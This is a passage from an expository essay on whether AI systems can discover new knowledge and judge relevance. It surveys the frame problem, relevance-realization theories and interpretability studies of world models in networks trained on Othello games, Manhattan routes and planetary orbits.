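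Suppose a model proposes a thousand wing shapes and a machine tests each one in a wind tunnel. The training algorithm then adjusts the model towards the proposals that gave the most lift, and the model proposes another thousand. The later proposals depend on measurements that appear in no earlier text, so the system is no longer learning only from records of what people already knew. Reinforcement learning against a mathematical checker is similar in this respect, because the checker's verdict on a new proof is also new information.

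Felin and Holweg cite research in which models deteriorated rapidly after training on their own output. This is a serious problem if developers feed the output back without testing it, because the model is then trained on its own mistakes. In the wing example, the wind tunnel supplies information that the model did not have. A computer simulation would do the same if it represented the air accurately enough.

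The critics answer that people still choose what to reward. Felin and Holweg point out that scientists set the goal for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They also describe the designers' choices of data, objectives and feedback as small theories of what is important. Wolf makes a similar point about Move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. He considers it an excellent answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would have been to invent the game.

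Zahavy applies the objection to systems built for research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, needs a measure of whether it is improving, but Einstein had no such measure of his progress toward a new theory of gravity. Zahavy also argues that the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, recombines existing concepts to improve its scores on set measures.

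These answers largely accept that a system can discover something nobody knew, but object that somebody else chose the target. That is different from objecting that the system is tied to the past. The Wrights did not choose an original target either, since people had wanted to fly for centuries. Their contribution was to divide the goal into three problems and find ways to test solutions to each. If engineers tell a model to maximise lift in a wind tunnel, they have already done much of this work. A model told only to build a flying machine would have to do that work itself.

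Csaszar (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, argues that AI can make business strategy if people first make strategy verifiable, but not if a chief executive just asks a language model for the company's next move. Making strategy verifiable would suit decisions whose results arrive quickly. But a company may wait ten years to learn whether a new product was a good idea. Similarly, Einstein predicted how much starlight would bend, but astronomers did not measure it until 1919. Before then, physicists had to decide whether his theory deserved their time without that result to check it against.

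## The view that pattern-based systems cannot weigh importance

Some critics argue that a system that works by finding patterns could never judge whether an untested theory, such as general relativity in 1915, deserves attention. They usually start with a simpler ability, picking out the facts relevant to a task, and argue that even this requires caring about the outcome.

### The frame problem

In the 1960s, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to plan by logical deduction. One of their examples was a person who looks up a phone number in a directory and dials it. At first they could not prove that the call would go through, because their premises did not imply that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the directory. They had to add this as a premise. A program with n actions and m changeable facts may need n × m statements about what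 stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that makes 100,000 statements, most of them trivial. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

One remedy is to have the program assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), shows why this is too simple. If a plan says to carry a plate to the table but doesn't mention the turkey on it, the program will assume the turkey is still in the kitchen. Logicians later found better methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

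By then, philosophers had borrowed the name for a wider problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, objects that the philosophers' versions are only superficially related to the original. If he is right, the logicians' success has little bearing on the wider problem.

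Dennett introduces that problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while this robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

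More knowledge would not have saved the second robot. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. It would still have to find that probability in time among others, such as the probability that the room contains no live elephants. He concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without first considering each item.

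Dennett thinks people face this problem too. Someone making a midnight snack knows countless facts, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and makes the sandwich without reviewing them. Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions of the frame problem and describes a continuing dispute about whether it is a problem for human cognition at all.

### Why relevance is hard to search for

Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after the robot acts. He argued that nobody can specify the relevant beliefs in advance, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. For example, a detective investigating a poisoning can ignore the tide tables until a witness mentions a boat. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) quotes Fodor's name for this difficulty, "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

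A small calculation shows how quickly an exhaustive search becomes impossible. Each fact can be either in or out of the set that matters, so n facts form 2ⁿ possible sets:

| Number of facts | Possible sets of relevant facts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe |

Checking 300 facts one at a time would take only 300 steps, but it could miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, a guest's peanut allergy affects a cook's choice of sauce only if the cook also knows that one of the sauces contains peanuts.

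People get by with rules of thumb that work well enough in familiar situations. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) accept that such rules narrow the search, but object that an agent must first recognise which kind of situation it is in. To do that, it has to notice the relevant features, which is the ability the rules were supposed to explain.

### From finding what is relevant to caring about it

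Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an early critic of AI, argued that the hard part of giving a machine common sense was getting it to know which facts were relevant in a given situation. He was replying to Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory and thought that a few million facts about everyday objects would be enough. According to Wheeler, Dreyfus traced the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

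Dreyfus thought that skilled people mostly cope without consulting such representations. When a ball rolls into the road, a driver brakes without first reviewing what she knows about balls and children. Her body, practice and needs make some things stand out. Dreyfus moved from relevance to caring because he held that a situation has significance only for a being with needs.

Dreyfus's account describes how people might avoid the search, but it leaves open whether a machine could avoid it in some other way. In 1992, he considered neural networks, which need no list of facts. He argued that a network would learn to make the associations people find appropriate only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a similarly vulnerable body. Language models now make many such associations without a body. Dreyfus could have replied that people had already put these associations into the training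 text, so the models did not learn them from their own experiences.

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about understanding language, which he tied directly to caring, without an argument about search. A reader understands why an insult hurts a character partly because she too has a self-image that somebody could damage. If understanding requires such a self-image, a program does not meet the requirement merely by predicting that the character will be hurt.

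Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers do very well. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. In Jaeger and colleagues' summary of his view, any way of describing the world is partial, and a person who cares takes responsibility for hers and stands by it, sometimes at great personal sacrifice.

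Suppose a pharmacist sees a prescription that gives a baby's weight as 70 kg. A program that only reckons will multiply 70 by the dose per kilogram. The pharmacist stops because she knows the number describes a real baby who could die. Here Smith's step to caring also helps explain performance, since someone who cares about the baby has a reason to check the number. But a programmer could add a rule that rejects impossible weights. The critics' argument is stronger for mistakes nobody anticipated, because no rule exists to catch them and somebody has to notice that something is wrong.

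### Must an agent be alive?

In 2012, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues published a theory of relevance realization, their name for the ability to find what matters. They compare relevance to biological fitness. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, so no list of traits could define fitness in every environment. Biologists can still explain how natural selection produces fit animals. Similarly, no property is common to everything relevant, but a theory could explain how an agent keeps adjusting what it attends to.

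On their account, competing strategies hold each other in check. For example, a student preparing for an exam can concentrate on one difficult topic or survey the whole course. As she finds out what she doesn't know, she shifts her effort between the two. Vervaeke later joined Jaeger and colleagues in criticising this account for taking the agent's goals for granted and for treating the division of effort as an algorithm. They argue that relevance realization requires life:

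1. Nobody can list in advance everything that might bear on a situation.
2. An algorithm works only within a frame, which is a fixed description of the possible facts, actions and goals.
3. Something must therefore supply the frame before the algorithm can run. If another algorithm does this, it needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. A feature of a situation is relevant to an agent if it helps or hinders the agent's goals.
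5. Only a living thing, which must keep itself going, has goals of its own.
6. Therefore, only living things can realize relevance, and no algorithm can fully capture how they do it.

The first three steps are about finding what is relevant, and the fourth and fifth introduce caring. Jaeger and colleagues sum up these last two by saying that "if you do not truly want or desire anything", you cannot realize what is relevant for you. They base wanting on the way organisms produce and repair themselves. A cell makes the enzymes it needs to make more enzymes, and it dies if this process stops, so some things are good or bad for it. By this standard, even a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison realizes relevance.

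The fifth step changes the meaning of "relevant". Relevance depends on a goal, but the goal can be someone else's. A patient's penicillin allergy is relevant to her treatment whether or not her doctor cares if she recovers. If "relevant for you" means relevant to your own needs, the argument may show that nothing is relevant for a language model, but it does not show that a model cannot find what is relevant for us.

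The regress in the third step is also less serious than it looks. A bacterium doesn't search for the right frame, because natural selection has already determined which chemicals it can detect. Training could do something comparable for a network by setting its weights. Jaeger and colleagues reply that programmers still supply the frame, if only indirectly. For a language model, that frame consists largely of its vocabulary of tokens. Tokens can describe nearly anything that people can put into words, including a fire in the room, which a chess program cannot represent. But somebody or something must still notice the fire and turn it into tokens, which is a major limitation for a model without sensors.

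Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world completely if we cannot do so for mathematics. The comparison may make their conclusion less surprising, but Gödel's theorem does not imply that organisms can grasp truths that programs cannot.

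Jaeger and colleagues also do not identify a task on which AI must fail, because they allow that algorithms can mimic relevance realization and deny only that an algorithm can capture the whole process. Even if life is necessary for judging importance, it is far from sufficient. They consider the difference between a bacterium's choices and a person's one of complexity, but a need to survive does not explain why the Riemann Hypothesis deserves more attention than another unsolved problem.

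### Ignoring without listing

Attention, the part of a language model that weights some tokens more heavily than others, gives the model a way to use relevant information without searching every possible set of facts. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a standard attention unit compares each token with itself and the ones before it, which makes about 50 million comparisons. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number, whereas adding a single fact to an exhaustive search over sets of facts doubles the work.

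Attention processes every token, so it doesn't ignore any of them unexamined. But it doesn't deduce each token's implications and then put them on a list, as Dennett's third robot did. A token with an attention weight near zero contributes very little to the result. The model's general knowledge isn't stored as a list of beliefs either. The same calculation that processes a question also uses some of what the model's weights encode to produce the answer.

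Fodor's point still has some force against this reply. Training shapes the comparisons based on what helped with past text, so the model may give little weight to a connection unlike any it has learned. Attention also cannot select a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the weights. In the poisoning case, the detective can ask whether anyone saw a boat, but a model would need tools or a person to find out.

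Dennett used the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that may work well but is unlike anything in biology, as wheels are unlike legs. The attention mechanism in AI models may be one. He meant it as a warning to researchers who want to explain human thought, and it is not an objection to a machine that only has to find the relevant facts.

### Borrowed values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that values originate in the need to stay alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors evolved a dislike of the taste. This reaction to taste takes the place of natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated animals that ate poisonous fruit. Heylighen holds that language models have no such drives and get their goals from users' prompts.

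Yet Heylighen reaches a different conclusion about relevance. People's writing shows what they praise, fear and consider worth mentioning, so a model trained on it learns human values along with human knowledge. According to Heylighen, this allows models to focus on what is relevant. He argues that an intelligence without values would run into the frame problem, because it would have too many possibilities to evaluate. So he accepts the link between relevance and values, but does not think the values must originate in the system that uses them.

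People also judge importance by values they do not share. A scholar of Judaism who is not religious herself can tell a caterer which dietary rules matter most to an observant family. Haugeland might reply that she takes the trouble to get it right because she cares about something, such as her reputation or the family's feelings. That is plausible, but her concerns still differ from the family's. If caring about one thing is enough for judging what matters to people who care about another, the critics have to explain why some other reason for accuracy, such as training that penalises errors, could not also be enough.

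They can answer that a model has only borrowed its values. Jaeger and colleagues cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that we cannot base what we care about on prior principles without an infinite regress. If someone asks why a hospital matters, we can say that it saves lives. If they then ask why that matters, we soon reach something we simply care about. A model can report where people's reasons end, but nothing matters to the model itself in this sense, the last of the four senses of importance described at the start.

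Borrowing could also affect the quality of a model's judgements. A model trained on everything biologists had written by 1870 would have had hardly any evidence that Mendel's work on heredity was important. But most biologists of the time overlooked it too, even though they were alive and had careers at stake, so having something at stake was evidently not enough for them to recognise its importance.

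A second difficulty arises when values in the record conflict. A town that cannot afford both a hospital and a flood wall will find good arguments for each. A model can set out what each choice would mean for different residents, but to recommend one, it must give some people's concerns more weight than others'. The townspeople face the same conflict, but they will live with the result, which gives them a claim to make the decision even if the model would predict the consequences better.

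People also get their values from others. A doctoral student learns from her supervisor which problems are worth solving, but if she spends five years on a dull problem, the experience may change her mind. A model whose weights are fixed after training does not learn from its bad recommendations unless developers retrain it on the outcomes or put a record of them in its prompt. Developers could reduce this disadvantage without giving the model a life to lose, at least where outcomes are known soon enough to be useful.

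### Tests in which someone else sets the task

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the frame problem into a written test. The model plays a city guide, and a visitor asks the way to the library. The prompt lists ten things about the city, including a broken-down car, free ice cream at a shopping mall, an apartment building that could collapse, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. The model has to decide which of them affect the route. In further questions, the path near a café is closed and the trip includes a train journey to a museum, so the train delays now matter.

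Oka gave the test to thirteen models or model versions, five times each, and had the answers scored out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Much smaller models did badly, and one scored zero every time.

These scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, was the only rater, and no people took the test for comparison. The scores also partly measure whether a model follows instructions. A small Llama model averaged 5.4 in its base version and 27.8 after training to follow instructions. Because the prompt includes the closed path and the museum from the start, a model never has to revise a plan it has already given. The test also leaves out the hardest part of Dennett's problem, because Oka had already reduced the whole city to ten facts.

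Other experiments add an irrelevant fact to a problem that models can usually solve. In a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, one problem described someone picking kiwis on three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total, although small kiwis still count. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, with a smaller but still considerable fall for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The models had probably learned to treat every number as relevant, because numbers in school problems nearly always are. The models tested are now two years old, so the results are little evidence of how often current ones make the same mistake.

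*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, September 2026) describes R3CON, a program that incorporates parts of Vervaeke's theory and helps a model answer questions about collections of documents too large for it to read at once. In one example, the documents are the letters, diaries and newspaper reports that make up the novel *Dracula*, and the question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were.

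A newspaper describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. On its own, the report has no clear connection with Dracula. But in the ship's log, the captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and other documents link the strange man on board to Dracula. Only a reader who combines these documents can count the captain among the victims. This is a small example of Fodor's difficulty, because the importance of one document depends on what the others contain.

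R3CON deals with it in three stages:

1. **Finding relevant information.** A model summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then reads every document again, this time with the first summaries of all the other documents, and writes new summaries.
2. **Organising it.** The model chooses a structure that suits the question, such as a table of deaths with names, causes and evidence, and fills it in from the original documents.
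3. **Answering.** The model writes and runs code to examine the structure, and uses the summaries to interpret what it finds.

Reading each of 300 documents twice in the first stage takes 600 readings, whereas there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of documents. The second reading can show that a detail matters even if it seemed irrelevant in the first, but a longer chain of clues may need more than two rounds.

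R3CON found all 13 victims, while none of the nine methods that Theologitis and colleagues compared it with could account for the deaths on the ship. One method missed them because the crew never identify Dracula by name. Another had dropped the deaths from its notes before it reached the evidence that he was on board. On two sets of questions about large document collections, R3CON beat the best competing method by 19.88 and 8.42 percentage points. A language model marked the answers, so the exact margins depend partly on its reliability.

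The program uses the parts of the theory that concern the task and repeated contact with the material. It leaves out the part that Jaeger and colleagues consider essential, which is that the system must keep itself alive. The user still supplies the goal. If she asked for every meal in the novel instead, R3CON would search for meals in the same way, and its summaries would leave out deaths unrelated to food.

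## Do correct answers come from structure or from shortcuts?

R3CON listed Dracula's victims correctly, but the model's training text probably included summaries of such a famous novel. The answer alone doesn't show how much of it came from combining the ship's log with the newspaper report and how much came from a memorized plot. The same doubt applies to most tests of language models. Researchers who look inside the networks have found both shortcuts and internal states that mirror the structure of a problem, sometimes contributing to the same answer.

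### Reading an internal state and changing it

Millière and Buckner use subject–verb agreement to explain the main methods. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should write "is". One hypothesis is that it does so because an internal state represents the subject as singular.

Researchers can look for such a state with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes a text. They run the model on many sentences, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

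score = w · h + b

is positive when the subject is plural and negative when it is singular. They then try the probe on new sentences, including some that mix singular and plural nouns, to rule out the nearest-noun shortcut.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, someone could work out from a café's receipts which days were hot, even if the owner never uses them that way. A probe can also detect something other than what it was meant to find. In experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

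To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. They change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. One way to turn "plural" into "singular" is to replace h with

h′ = h − 2 (w · h + b) w / ‖w‖²

This reverses the sign of the score and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. For example, if h = (2, 5), w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the score is 2, which means plural. The formula gives h′ = (−2, 5), with a score of −2. If the model now writes "is" where it would have written "are", the state helped to determine the verb. Researchers should also try equally large changes in random directions, because almost any large enough change can make an answer wrong.

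The two methods together can explain a mistake. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe gives "plural", and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably chose the wrong verb because it had represented the subject as plural.

Interventions can also mislead, because a network may compensate for the damage. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its attention units copy the name into the answer. When researchers suppressed one of them, units in later layers copied the name instead. So even if the answer stays the same after a component is removed, that component may have been producing it before.

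### Answers drawn towards familiar text

Interventions can reveal shortcuts as well as confirm structure. In a 2025 study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, researchers trained GPT-2 to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But some actors' names appeared mostly in one kind of review, and the network had learned to use them. Attention units used the name to influence the classification before the network had fully processed the review. When the researchers replaced the name with that of an actor associated with the opposite verdict, the classification often flipped.

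In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for a more general shortcut. They expected to find traces of next-token prediction (autoregression) even in tasks that have nothing to do with probability. The paper compares these traces to back pain, which people suffer partly because the human spine evolved from that of four-legged animals. The researchers used the training objective only to form predictions, which they then tested, so they did not commit the fallacy of inferring a system's limits from its objective.

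They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks with definite answers. In one, the model had to decode a cipher by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. The procedure is equally simple whatever the message says, yet GPT-4 did much better when the message was an ordinary sentence:

| Task for GPT-4 | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% when the answer is a probable sentence | 13% when it is an improbable string of words |
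| Reverse the order of words | 97% when the answer is a probable sentence | 53% when it is improbable |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% with the most common rules | 23% with a rare variant |
| Encode a message by shifting letters 13 places | 21% when the message is probable | 11% when it is improbable |

The mistakes were often fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted by 13 places, which is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

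GPT-4 decoded 13% of the improbable messages correctly. These are very unlikely to have been in its training text, so it was not simply repeating memorised text. It more likely combined an unreliable decoding procedure with a strong bias toward wording that people commonly use. Suppose the procedure alone favours the right word over a rival by four to one, but the rival is ten times as common in that position. Together, these make the rival 2.5 times as likely, so the model writes the wrong word. People make the same kind of mistake when they misread a word in bad handwriting as a more common one.

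These percentages describe models from 2023. McCoy and colleagues also left post-training out of their analysis because it was much shorter than pretraining. Developers have since added long periods of reinforcement learning, and a model connected to a programming tool can decode the cipher with a few lines of code. The figures are therefore good evidence that expectations about text can override a procedure, but they are not good evidence of how often this happens today.

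### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to rhyme "out" in an ABAB poem. The researchers call such cases "Potemkin understanding", after the fake village fronts that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Queloz and Beckmann object that GPT-4o's apparent understanding had some substance, because it recognised its own bad rhyme afterwards. As with other wrong answers, we can't tell from the poem alone whether a suitable mechanism was missing, inactive or outweighed. Writing a rhyme is also harder than checking one, for people as well as models. To check a rhyme, the model has both words in front of it, whereas to write one it must find a word that fits both the sound and the sense.

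Two other findings show that a sound mechanism can be active while the answer is wrong. One concerns arguments such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." This is valid in traditional logic, but models are less likely to accept it than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. Researchers found a circuit that correctly tracked whether the form of such arguments was valid, but other components responded to the absurd content and outweighed that circuit. In the other case, models failed to close brackets correctly. When researchers amplified the more reliable components already in these models, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

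### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known evidence for structure comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. Millière and Buckner report that probes could read the positions of the discs from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations so that a square appeared to hold the other player's disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

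Memorising games would not easily explain this. The list of moves was the same before and after the change, so a network that went straight from the list to a memorised continuation should have given the same output both times.

Later work complicates this result. According to Millière and Buckner, the network seems to work out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose results it adds together. The network uses its internal board to choose a legal move, but there is no evidence that it also uses the board to try out future moves, as a player does when thinking ahead.

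Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that the usual tests of such networks are too easy. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is hardly ever full.

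Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a network treats two sequences of moves alike when both lead to the same position. Li's two Othello networks had scored about the same on the older tests, but on this one the network trained on computer-generated games did well and the network trained on championship games usually failed. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, the first network kept playing almost perfectly and the second failed immediately. Good players avoid bad moves, so championship games cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

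### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the same test on a larger problem. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, such as "N NW NE", and had to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random wandering. The first had 89 million weights and the second 1.5 billion, which is small by current standards.

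The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97% of the routes the first network proposed were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection for more than 90% of positions, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

But two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on random wandering scored 0.50 on this test and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they forced a detour at 1% of turns, only about two thirds of the shortest-route network's journeys remained valid. They concluded that the networks were very far from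 recovering the map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the network trained on random wandering and found a separate direction in its activations for almost every intersection. To check whether the network used these directions, they let it make one move to an intersection next to the destination. They then subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the one for another, from which a different move was needed. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that was right for the new intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used the direction for a random intersection.

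They also found a state, which they call a goal compass, that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but could no longer reliably reach distant destinations.

They explain the errors by saying that the network often loses its place on a good map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation, so the directions for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger. This often does no harm, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions. But it can produce an illegal move when the network has already made many moves and is still far from the destination. The training data contained almost no such positions. Training journeys began about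 nine moves from the destination, while the typical distance was 32 in the test that produced the strange map.

This also helps explain the result of a check by Vafa and colleagues. They added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the network's routes. They inferred that the network's map itself must be wrong. But if the mistakes come from losing track of the position, they are not random, and a reconstruction algorithm could turn a run of related mistakes into a false street.

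Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the true corner after every move. The share of turns or routes that went wrong in the long-distance test fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on journeys with forced detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score on the same-corner test from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation for many of the errors, but a good part of the failures remained. Their map is also less complete for streets than for intersections. In one test, they activated a corner and gave the network a legal move. The correct corner's signal grew most for 77% of streets.

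The defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Using their own method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one of these networks and 17% in another, compared with 99.6% in the network trained on random wandering. A network trained only on efficient journeys can apparently learn to produce them without learning most of the map, much like the Othello network trained only on championship games.

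Performance also depends on a network's shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers improved results on the taxi problem considerably, while making each layer wider hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-weight network with a narrower one that had the same number of layers. The narrower network had a similar map but lost its place about a third as often.

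### Good predictions of orbits, and the law of gravity

Vafa also led a study of planetary motion, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which asks whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. The force between two bodies is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The study's method is to train the network further on small sets of examples of some new quantity, such as force, and see how it generalises. If it had already learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should be enough to steer it towards Newton's law. The network, about the size of GPT-2, predicted orbits very accurately after training on 20 billion tokens, but the law did not emerge.

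Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original study encoded coordinates. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two tokens, so the network has to learn which intervals are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned this only roughly. A probe that predicted the coordinates from the token vectors explained 86% of their variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute distances or their inverse squares.

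They then changed the design in three ways:

1. They gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs.
2. They added noise to the positions it saw in training, so that small errors in its own predictions did less damage later.
3. They limited how far back it could look.

With the first two changes, the network fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued it, as Kepler described the planets' orbits without using forces. When it was given only the most recent positions, it developed internal states that represented the force, as in Newton's theory. Having a longer history of positions had allowed it to predict well without Newton's law.

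Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original method damaged what it was supposed to measure, because further training changes a network's weights. In their replication of the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on the masses, which stay constant. They instead left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe. On systems unlike those in training, they report that the probe achieved a correlation above 0.90 with the quantities physics predicts, compared with about 0.05 for methods that adapt the network.

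This makes the original negative result less convincing, but it does not establish that the network uses Newton's law. For a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration a is given approximately by three successive positions:

r(t + Δt) − 2 r(t) + r(t − Δt) ≈ a Δt²

The force on a planet is its mass times its acceleration. So if a network has accurately predicted the planet's next position and still holds the last two positions, a probe can recover the acceleration by addition and subtraction. This works whether the network made its prediction by calculating a force or by extending an ellipse. Internò and colleagues' own analysis supports this, since they derive a limit on the probe's error that shrinks as the network's predictions improve.

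An intervention could test whether the network uses Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law of gravitation. Researchers could double the distance from the sun that the network's internal state represents. If the network uses Newton's law, the acceleration in its predicted path should fall to a quarter. They could also give the planet a sudden push in the middle of its recorded path. A network that works from the last few positions would soon predict correctly again, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole path would make errors, because the points before and after the push belong to different ellipses.

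### Tracing answers through a commercial model

Networks trained only on taxi routes or orbits may differ from the language models people use. Queloz and Beckmann describe detailed studies, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

Most individual units in such a network respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first one's calculations. In the second network, only a few units are active at a time, and each tends to stand for one recognisable concept. The researchers could then calculate how much each active unit contributed to later ones and draw the result as a graph leading from the question to the answer.

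When Claude completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", units for Dallas activated units for Texas. These combined with units for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model therefore took the intermediate step a person would take. But a shortcut also contributed to the answer, because the graph contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, two words that often occur together.

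In a medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model was prompted for another symptom to ask about, and its answer was disturbed vision. In the graph, the path to this answer ran through units for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question did not name. When the researchers suppressed these units, the model's top answer became loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. Units for that diagnosis had also been active. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would want this kind of evidence, but it concerns one question, and the graph only approximates the model's calculation.

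Claude's method of adding 36 and 59, which differed from the one it described, is harder to classify as structure or shortcut. It estimated the sum at about 92. Knowing that the last digit is 5 is then enough to find the answer, as long as the estimate is within four of the true sum. Here 95 is three away from 92, and the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is seven away. The estimate comes from stored associations between sums and their answers, so the method may fail for numbers that rarely appear in text.

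Current reasoning models write out long working before they answer. This working may help them reach the answer, but, like Claude's mistaken account of its own method, it is not a reliable record of how they did so. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense.

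### A general procedure for addition

Clearer evidence of a general procedure comes from a small network that learned to add as on a clock, where eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. At first it seemed only to have memorised its examples. Queloz and Beckmann report that a researcher left the training running while on holiday and returned to find that the network could suddenly solve sums that were not among its training examples. It had replaced the memorised examples with a simpler calculation.

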